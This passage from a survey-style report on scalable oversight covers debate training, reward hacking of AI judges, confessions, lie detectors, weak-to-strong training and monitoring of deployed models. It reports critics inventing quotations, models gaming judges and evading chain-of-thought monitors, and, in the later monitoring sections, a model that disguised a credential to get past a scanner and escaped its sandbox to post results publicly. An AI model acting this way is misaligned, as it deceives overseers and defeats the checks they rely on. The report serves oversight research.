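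Here $g$ is the general rating, and $\alpha$ is the number of points of skill gained per point of general ability. This shape fitted a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. Engels and colleagues then fitted curves to four games that resemble oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard wins by choosing the right one.
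- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that must still pass its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

Success also depends on whether developers can build a chain of overseers. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step has a smaller gap, but the whole chain fails if any step fails. Let $D$ be the total gap in general ability and $A$ the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini, both in Elo points. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both players, a chain of $n$ equal steps succeeds with probability

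$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

With a gap of 500 points and a Guard advantage of 200 points, a single step succeeds 15% of the time, and the best chain, which has two steps, succeeds 18% of the time. With an advantage of 600 points, using three steps instead of one raises the success rate from 64% to 79%. Chaining helps only if the Guard already has an advantage at equal ability. Otherwise it lowers the chance of success, because every added step is another chance to fail.

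The next table gives the estimated success rates when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer. On the Chatbot Arena scale, this gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The rates assume the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay level |
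| Mafia | 13.5% | Both improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay level |

At this gap, the judge in Debate is barely better than chance. Debate looks much safer than the other games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, a random Guard would almost never win, so the success rates reflect some skill, although oversight still fails about nine times in ten.

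In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from greater ability than their opponents do, so longer chains become worthwhile as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, attackers gain more, and beyond a certain gap a chain no longer helps. This is because more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder for the Guard to spot.

### Extending the curves to superhuman models

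The estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested. They may not, because the researchers' own theory predicts that skill eventually levels off. For most games nobody knows where that happens, and data from below the limit can't be used to predict it. If the Guard reached its limit first, every further 400 points of Houdini skill would cut the odds of successful oversight tenfold.

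Chatbot Arena ratings are also a problematic measure of ability, and they are least reliable for the superhuman models that the forecast is about. The ratings come from people's preferences between answers, and people may fail to recognise superhuman answers as better, or may prefer answers that only look better.

The fitted trends could also fail if a model found a new way to manipulate its monitor. In Wargames, stronger models tried much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they escaped no more often. As in the ASD benchmark, the models misbehaved because prompts told them to, and a model asked to play an escaping AI may reveal little about one that tries to escape without being asked. Khan and colleagues' result that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate has a similar weakness, because it covers one generation of models, which had all learned a habit of honesty.

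Chaining adds two assumptions. The formula multiplies the steps as if their failures were independent, but models trained in similar ways may share blind spots that let the same deception pass at every level. The theory also assumes that a Houdini that loses can be trusted as the Guard in the next step. But catching a backdoor shows that a model is untrustworthy, and turning it into a reliable overseer is the task of training-time oversight, which none of these games tests.

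Even a high success rate is not enough when oversight is used repeatedly. If each round has an independent 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance of keeping control falls below one half after 69 rounds. At Backdoor Code's 90% failure rate, that chance would fall to 10% after one round.

The curves are more useful when the gap in capability between the two models is small. A company that wants last year's model to monitor this year's can have the two play these games against each other and measure the result directly, without extrapolating. Engels and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis in more realistic settings, including RLHF, where the overseer's judgments would change the model it oversees.

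## Experiments that train models under oversight

Only a training run can show what behaviour a model learns because an oversight protocol rewards it, and training-time oversight depends on that behaviour. Prompting and selection show how the protocol treats behaviour that the model already has.

### Early runs

The first experiments of this kind trained models to debate about stories that the judge could not read. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on a project at Anthropic in which judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. The project also trained the judge, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better debating. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and others trained debaters against copies of themselves. Judge accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but training consultants produced no such gain.

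Both projects assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time, as Kenton and colleagues point out, so half of the training rewarded models for defending falsehoods well. Assigning answers is reasonable if the aim is to inform a judge, but it can't show whether a model that chooses its own answer would learn to choose the true one.

In prover-verifier games, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others tested at OpenAI in 2024, the model being trained writes its own solutions. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. A larger prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions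 and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. But the rewards depended on knowing which solutions were correct, so the method as tested needs an answer key.

### Debate with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues published the most direct test so far in August 2026. They started from a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash that had learned from example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and the team held back half for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

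The experiment compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, a solver model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in favour. In debate, a critic read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted, and the critic received $1-r$. The same network learned both roles under different prompts, and each role's private reasoning was hidden from the judge and the other player. The third version rewarded the solver according to the answer key, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The other two versions used the key only for measurement.

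In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In debate, reward rose less, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of right and wrong ones that it rejects. Then

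$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.52. If training makes the solutions more persuasive, and the judge then accepts 68 right ones and 25 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93 but MCC falls to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed level for much longer in debate.

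| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

To put the difference in context, the researchers use a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a method covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} \approx 0.45$$

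The widely quoted 45% is therefore a gain of about two percentage points. It is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The result also depends on the floor. With the judge's own 66.7% as the floor, the baseline recovers 56% of the gap and debate 76%, so even training with an unaided judge improved the model considerably before the hacking became dominant.

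Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in their settings, while the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds.

The plateau matters more than the two points because on a fuzzy task nobody can tell when accuracy peaks. A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline at its peak and lose little, but that developer wouldn't need a judge. Without an answer key, a method that stays near its best accuracy is more useful than the table suggests.

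The runs also point to a possible reason why models learn to hack. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge still earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on old ones. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a small number of hackable tasks in a training set could worsen behaviour on many others.

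Simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop the later decline. In preliminary tests, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. This is some evidence against the suggestion from Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments that a fixed critic might be enough, although the two groups used different models and tasks.

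### A critic that hacks the judge

Debate moved part of the hacking from the solver to the critic. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Accuracy then collapsed, because a solver that loses whatever it writes gets no information about which of its solutions are right.

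The critic also has an advantage because it moves second. It can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for an attack it hasn't seen. Kenton and colleagues offset this advantage by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. They expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

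A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction, and critics ended up behaving the same way under either prompt. They found real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques that used bold type and capitals to demand a verdict against a "catastrophic" flaw. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

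Similar critics appeared in a smaller 2026 experiment at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacked it, and a judge decided. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, the accuracy of proposals rose more under debate than when the judge read the proposal alone, but less than with an answer key. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, because that judge could recognise nearly all the right answers from the start.

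In the longer version of the protocol, in which the critic had the last word, the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge had begun to reject correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong language. Sometimes it agreed that the proposal was right, then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The accuracy result is tentative because the published curves come from one random seed and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and suspect that this is why the project had to restrict the debaters' reasoning to leave room for improvement.

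### Whether a dishonest critic matters

The solver's proposals were able to improve while the judge deteriorated because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, not from the judge's accuracy. Suppose that 70% of solutions are right, and that with a mild critic the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A critic that bluffs about everything might lower those rates to 50% and 10%. The judge's accuracy would fall from 75% to 62%, but a right solution's advantage over a wrong one would grow from 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning methods that compare several attempts at the same problem ignore a drop in reward that affects all of them equally.

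This supports the DeepMind team's position that it is acceptable for the critic to lie, since developers keep only the solver's first answer. One of the team's own tests also supports it. When they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the judge performed worse, but the solver still became about as accurate as usual.

However, the advantage of being right can also shrink, and it disappears when the critic wins every time, as happened without word limits. The solver may also learn to write whatever best withstands confident but unfounded criticism, which may not be the most accurate solution when problems are less clear-cut than contest mathematics.

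The third reason is that the critic and the solver in the DeepMind experiment share their weights, so developers who discard the critic's text still deploy the model that learned to write it. The researchers worry that rewarding coding agents for tampering with tests can teach them a broader lesson, and that concern applies equally to a model rewarded for inventing quotations. They mention that the two roles could interfere with each other's learning and that separate networks would double the memory required. But they did not test whether the finished solver was more likely to deceive in other settings, so it is too early to say that the critic's dishonesty is harmless.

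When debate is used as a check at inference time, its output is the judge's verdict, so a critic that persuades the judge to reject correct work makes the check worse.

Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for being right, in runs where the solver stayed fixed. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. This suggests that the model could often recognise a wrong solution but could not convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too unlikely to change its first verdict. Better critics would do little to help such a judge. The MATS researchers suggest changing the rules instead, for example by penalising a critic when the proposer can show that a complaint is spurious, or by having both sides make their final statements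 at the same time.

### Training the prover and the estimator

Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train prover-estimator debate, in a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They used small Llama models, with one, three or eight billion parameters, and questions about long stories. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

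After every round, the estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on subclaims, and after every fifth round the prover learned from its reward. Neither improved much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Training barely changed the prover, as a measure of its distance from the original model stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50% throughout.

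Guan and Hou's results are too weak to support their conclusion that the incentives in the theory do not carry over to models trained in this way, or the claim in their abstract that agents converge on strategies for exploiting the estimator. The prover hardly changed, so it did not converge on any strategy, and they concede that a frozen prover would probably have done as well. The theorem concerns players close to an equilibrium, which these players never approached.

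The experiment shows that a model must be able to break a claim into relevant parts and hold sensible opinions about them before the protocol can start to work. Guan and Hou recommend teaching these skills separately before letting the players compete. Training time was also an obstacle, since the run with the largest model took four days for 120 rounds. Their debates were shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's defense against obfuscation remains untested in training.

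### Judges that reason

Another way to protect the reward is to let the judge think for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests, which have no answer key. They treated the verdicts of a fairly strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then used these models as judges to train three other models. Some judges scored at once, and others reasoned first.

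On a fixed set of answers, the best reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than the largest judge without reasoning did, scoring 89.3 against 87.8 on a measure where 100 is perfect. The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Models trained by judges without reasoning eventually earned nearly the full 9 points from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and neither a written marking scheme nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. Models trained by reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. Those scores climbed slowly for several hundred steps and then rose sharply.

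The researchers read about 100 answers from one of the best-scoring models and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned instead to write text that argued for a high score, and the judge accepted it. The scores alone would have suggested that reasoning judges had succeeded. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about this trick, but it still gave high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

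Liu and colleagues found that the effect depended on how the judge was trained. When they trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the models trained with those judges fooled only their own judge. A judge that learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning may therefore inherit that model's weaknesses, so that a model that learns to exploit the judge can also exploit the stronger model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may also share some weaknesses because both come from OpenAI.

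This complicates research on fuzzy tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future experiments could use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. In this case, such a judge would have given rapidly rising scores to a model that had stopped doing its task. The judge kept out of training needs different weaknesses from the one that gives the reward, and someone also has to read the model's answers.

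### Accuracy is not honesty

The DeepMind and MATS runs measure whether answers are right. A model can become more accurate by learning more mathematics without becoming more honest, and an honest model can be wrong. Testing honesty requires evidence of what the model believes.

The DeepMind runs in which the solver was told to give wrong answers come closest to testing deliberate deception of the judge. At the start of training, some of the solver's solutions mentioned the instruction. Training removed the behaviour, but the solver was following a prompt, not lying to gain a reward.

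Debate training made the solver more accurate, but it may have made the critic less honest. Early in training, the critic often conceded that correct solutions were correct, but later it attacked them. Some of those attacks were probably dishonest and not just mistaken, since the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Other researchers have tried to reward honesty more directly.

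### Rewarding confessions

A model that has broken a rule can usually earn more reward by hiding it, because the same reward covers both its work and its account of that work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for rewarding the two separately. After its main answer, the model writes a confession saying whether it followed its instructions or took shortcuts. The model is rewarded for confessing honestly and is not penalized for admitting a fault, Çelebi (2025) reports in *OpenAI wants its AI to confess to hacking and breaking rules*. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, and the trained model admitted violations when asked.

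A simple example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a grader can always confirm a specific admission, such as "I changed the test so that it would pass", but catches a false denial only 20% of the time. If an accepted confession, whether an admission or a denial, earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, a model that has cheated earns 1 on average by admitting it and 0.8 by denying it. If the developer also deducts half a point for every fault that the model admits or the grader catches, admitting it earns 0.5 and denying it earns 0.7, so the penalty makes lying the better choice even with the same grader.

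Like critique, the idea relies on a specific complaint being easier to check than a fault is to find, but here the complaint comes from the model that committed the fault. It still needs a grader that catches some false denials. If a superhuman model took a shortcut that no grader could recognise, an honest admission would earn no more than a denial. The grader must also reject confessions to faults that never happened, or the model could earn its point by confessing to everything.

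Confessions alone don't stop a model from taking shortcuts, because it keeps whatever reward it received for them. They are mainly useful as information for developers who want to repair a training task and people who want to check a finished model's work. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, so its report can be honest even when its answer is wrong.

### Lie detectors in labelling

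Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor while keeping the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Cundy and Gleave's method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), tries to reduce this risk by using the detector only to sort training examples before reinforcement learning. Answers that the detector flags go to an expensive reviewer who can recognise a lie, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who tends to prefer an undetected lie to the truth. A reward model then learns from both reviewers' choices, and the policy learns from the reward model.

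The experiments use formulas in place of both reviewers. The Bradley-Terry model turns the rewards for truthful answers, caught lies and missed lies into choices, so a missed lie has a 73% chance of being chosen over a truthful answer, and a caught lie has a 12% chance. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that undetected lying therefore remains the best policy, however good the detector is. A good detector helps because it leaves few missed lies in the data, perhaps too few for the reward model to learn what they have in common.

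That protection might not last, since larger models learn patterns from fewer examples. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested whether it lasts in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They trained Llama models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. The model's instructions contained a damaging fact, for example that an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and a user then asked about it. A reply counted as deceptive if it contradicted the instructions or, in some of the examples, if it left the fact out.

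When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deceptive answers fell from 34% of all answers for the smallest trained model to 14% for the largest. The trend was also clear with detectors that caught 80% or 90% of lies, and it appeared in a second model family, Qwen3, at the higher detection rates. The figure for the largest model comes from a single run.

With the weaker detectors, larger reward models became better at favouring undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. The larger policies still lied less, partly because they had lied less before reinforcement learning began and a penalty kept them close to that starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the starting model's honesty mattered about as much as the reward model's preferences. That initial honesty could fade in longer training runs or with a looser penalty.

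The expensive reviewer turned out to be unnecessary in these tests when the detection rate was high. Models were about as honest under a cheaper method, in which the developer rejects every flagged answer. That method is safe only if the detector rarely flags truthful answers, which depends on its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set detectors to catch 90% of lies. One trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama answers and 1.9% of truthful Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other collections of lies flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. With those detectors, experts would have to review at least 4,300 of every 10,000 truthful Qwen answers, instead of 190. A detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the truthful answers written by one mid-sized Llama model.

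SOLiD gives better evidence about honesty than the debate runs do, because the model is given the relevant fact, so a false reply is unlikely to be an innocent mistake. But this also makes the task easier than the ones scalable oversight is meant for, since anyone who reads the instructions can see that the reply is false. The researchers expect that a monitor that only read the text would outperform their detector on this task. A detector that uses the model's internals would be most valuable when the model knows something no reader can check, but nobody has reliable labels for training it in that case.

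### Relying on generalisation

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, even though some of them will be wrong. The strong model might learn to copy the errors. But from its earlier training, it may already understand the task better than the supervisor does, and the labels may only need to show it which task to do. Collin Burns and others at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training larger models, up to GPT-4, on labels from small ones.

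"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured the results by performance gap recovered (PGR). The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after learning from it, and correct labels would have brought it to 90%, the PGR is 50%. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor of about GPT-2's ability came close to the level of GPT-3.5, provided that training also reinforced its confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. On predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task that matters most to RLHF, plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap.

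The labels are fixed before the strong model sees them, so the model can't try out answers and learn which errors its supervisor accepts. This avoids much of the pressure that produced impersonated judges and invented quotations. Cundy and Gleave similarly found that learning from a fixed set of answers led to less deception than reinforcement learning. Fixed labels don't help with errors that follow a pattern. If people consistently prefer a certain kind of falsehood, a strong model can learn to predict what people believe instead of what is true, and both would fit the labels equally well.

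Burns and others warned that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. Small models' errors may be hard for a large model to imitate, whereas human errors would probably be easy for a superhuman model to predict. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, which would not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

Later work has tried to improve the supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used arguments from strong debaters to train the weak model before it labelled the data, so its judge learns, unlike the fixed judge in the DeepMind work. Wenkai Yang and others (2024) studied what the strong model does where its supervisor knows nothing. They gave models two goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and found that some behaved well on questions the weak supervisor understood and badly on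 others. The effect grew as the gap in capability widened. A high PGR would not have revealed it, because average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors are concentrated where the supervisor cannot check.

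## Oversight of AI systems in use

Software companies and AI laboratories already use models that produce more work than their staff can read, and some have published figures on how they check it. Most of these figures concern code, because software teams record every change and review. Unlike short experiments, the figures show what reviewers do under a real workload over months.

### More code and less review

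*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured their work in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

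The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. An AI reviewer checked 84%, up from about 19%.

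People still reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests before the change there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

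The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say this measure would miss many defects and any decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so an undiscovered security hole would not affect the figure. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may have changed less.

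*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before across nearly three times as much code. The share of pull requests that received a human review held up better, staying around 80% for those without signs of AI use. It was typically eight points lower for those with such signs, though this gap disappears when every contributor counts equally. For accounts that submit changes automatically in bulk, the share fell below 30%.

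The laboratories' own code is mostly private. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. The figures from the software company fit this view, since its reviewers presumably still understood the code they had time to read.

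### Automated code review

OpenAI has an AI model review every pull request made inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding model, Codex. Earlier reviewers were usually given only the changed lines, but this one can search the whole codebase and run the code. If it finds a problem, it leaves a comment, and the code's author decides what to do about it.

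The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code that people wrote. These are the closest thing to published accuracy figures for a check in daily use at a frontier lab, but they don't show whether the reviewer was right, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one.

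Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is right, $V$ the cost that a right comment saves, $c_v$ the cost of checking it, and $c_f$ the further damage that a false alarm does. The expected value of the comment is then

$$pV - c_v - (1-p)\,c_f$$

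which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c_v + c_f}{V + c_f}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten, and catching an ordinary bug saves an hour. The reviewer should comment only if it is at least 21% sure. If catching the fault would save 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A reviewer set up for ordinary bugs will therefore comment far too rarely on possible deliberate sabotage, unless it can tell which faults would be the most damaging.

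The team would not use this reviewer as a source of reward in training. False alarms matter less in training because no developer has to read them, and a training check can use information about the task that a reviewer of real code lacks. The team also warns that training a model too hard against a checker may teach it an overcautious or stylised way of writing that makes its code harder to review. OpenAI, at least, uses different checkers to oversee code during training and in use.

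The reviewer's miss rate is harder to establish. The researchers tested it on faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It caught a large share of the serious ones even with little computing time, though it did worse on Codex's code than on human code. But the test leaves out any faults that the earlier reviewer missed. The reviewer and the author of the code are also the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. To watch for this, the team compares how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in Codex's code and in human code. They consider the two rates similar enough to be reassuring, but the rate for Codex is lower, which could mean that its code contains fewer faults worth fixing or that the reviewer is worse at finding them.

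They call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee. OpenAI has since gone further in replacing human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether a coding agent may take an action outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. Previously, users had to approve such actions themselves or give the agent full access.

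### Monitoring sequences of actions

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved when used inside the company. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked it for handling a login credential, it disguised the credential and carried on. In another case, its user had told it to post results only to the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused the model's use.

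The model returned to use with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user is well placed to know what the task required, but also wants it finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no catch rate or false-alarm rate. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. Rating this as low severity seems to credit the monitor for an outcome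 that was due to luck. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since the model returned, but it might not have seen an evasion that succeeded completely.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A model planning to cheat may write down the plan, even if the finished work looks normal.

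OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring in August 2026, after finding that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system with several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

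OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These teams decide whether the activity continues, whereas the user made that decision for flagged sessions under the arrangement described in July. Up to an hour may pass before the teams pause the activity, which is as long as the earlier model took to escape its sandbox. The system can limit the damage from a slow attack, but only network isolation or the model's own good behaviour could stop a fast, irreversible one.

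Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Before August, some training and other use of models with tools had no such monitoring. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate for this system. Serious breaches are presumably rare, so most alerts could be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

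OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's technical documentation calls the change a "substantial decrease".

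OpenAI points out that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to hide something, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, a model can receive fewer flags either because it behaves better or because the monitor misses more. If each model took 100 seriously bad actions, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same behaviour. The other evaluations make it likely that some of the improvement is real, but how much cannot be determined from the flags alone. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

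### Estimating what the checks miss

Almost everything known about these checks comes from the companies that run them, and they can choose which successes and failures to publish. Even a company that published everything could not calculate its miss rate from a log of flags, because the log omits the failures that every check missed.

It could estimate the rate by having two different checks examine the same sessions. Let $a$ be the number of bad actions that the first check finds, $b$ the number that the second finds, and $c$ the number that both find. If the checks are independent, the first should catch the same share of all $N$ bad actions as it does of the $b$ that the second found. So $a/N \approx c/b$, which gives

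$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

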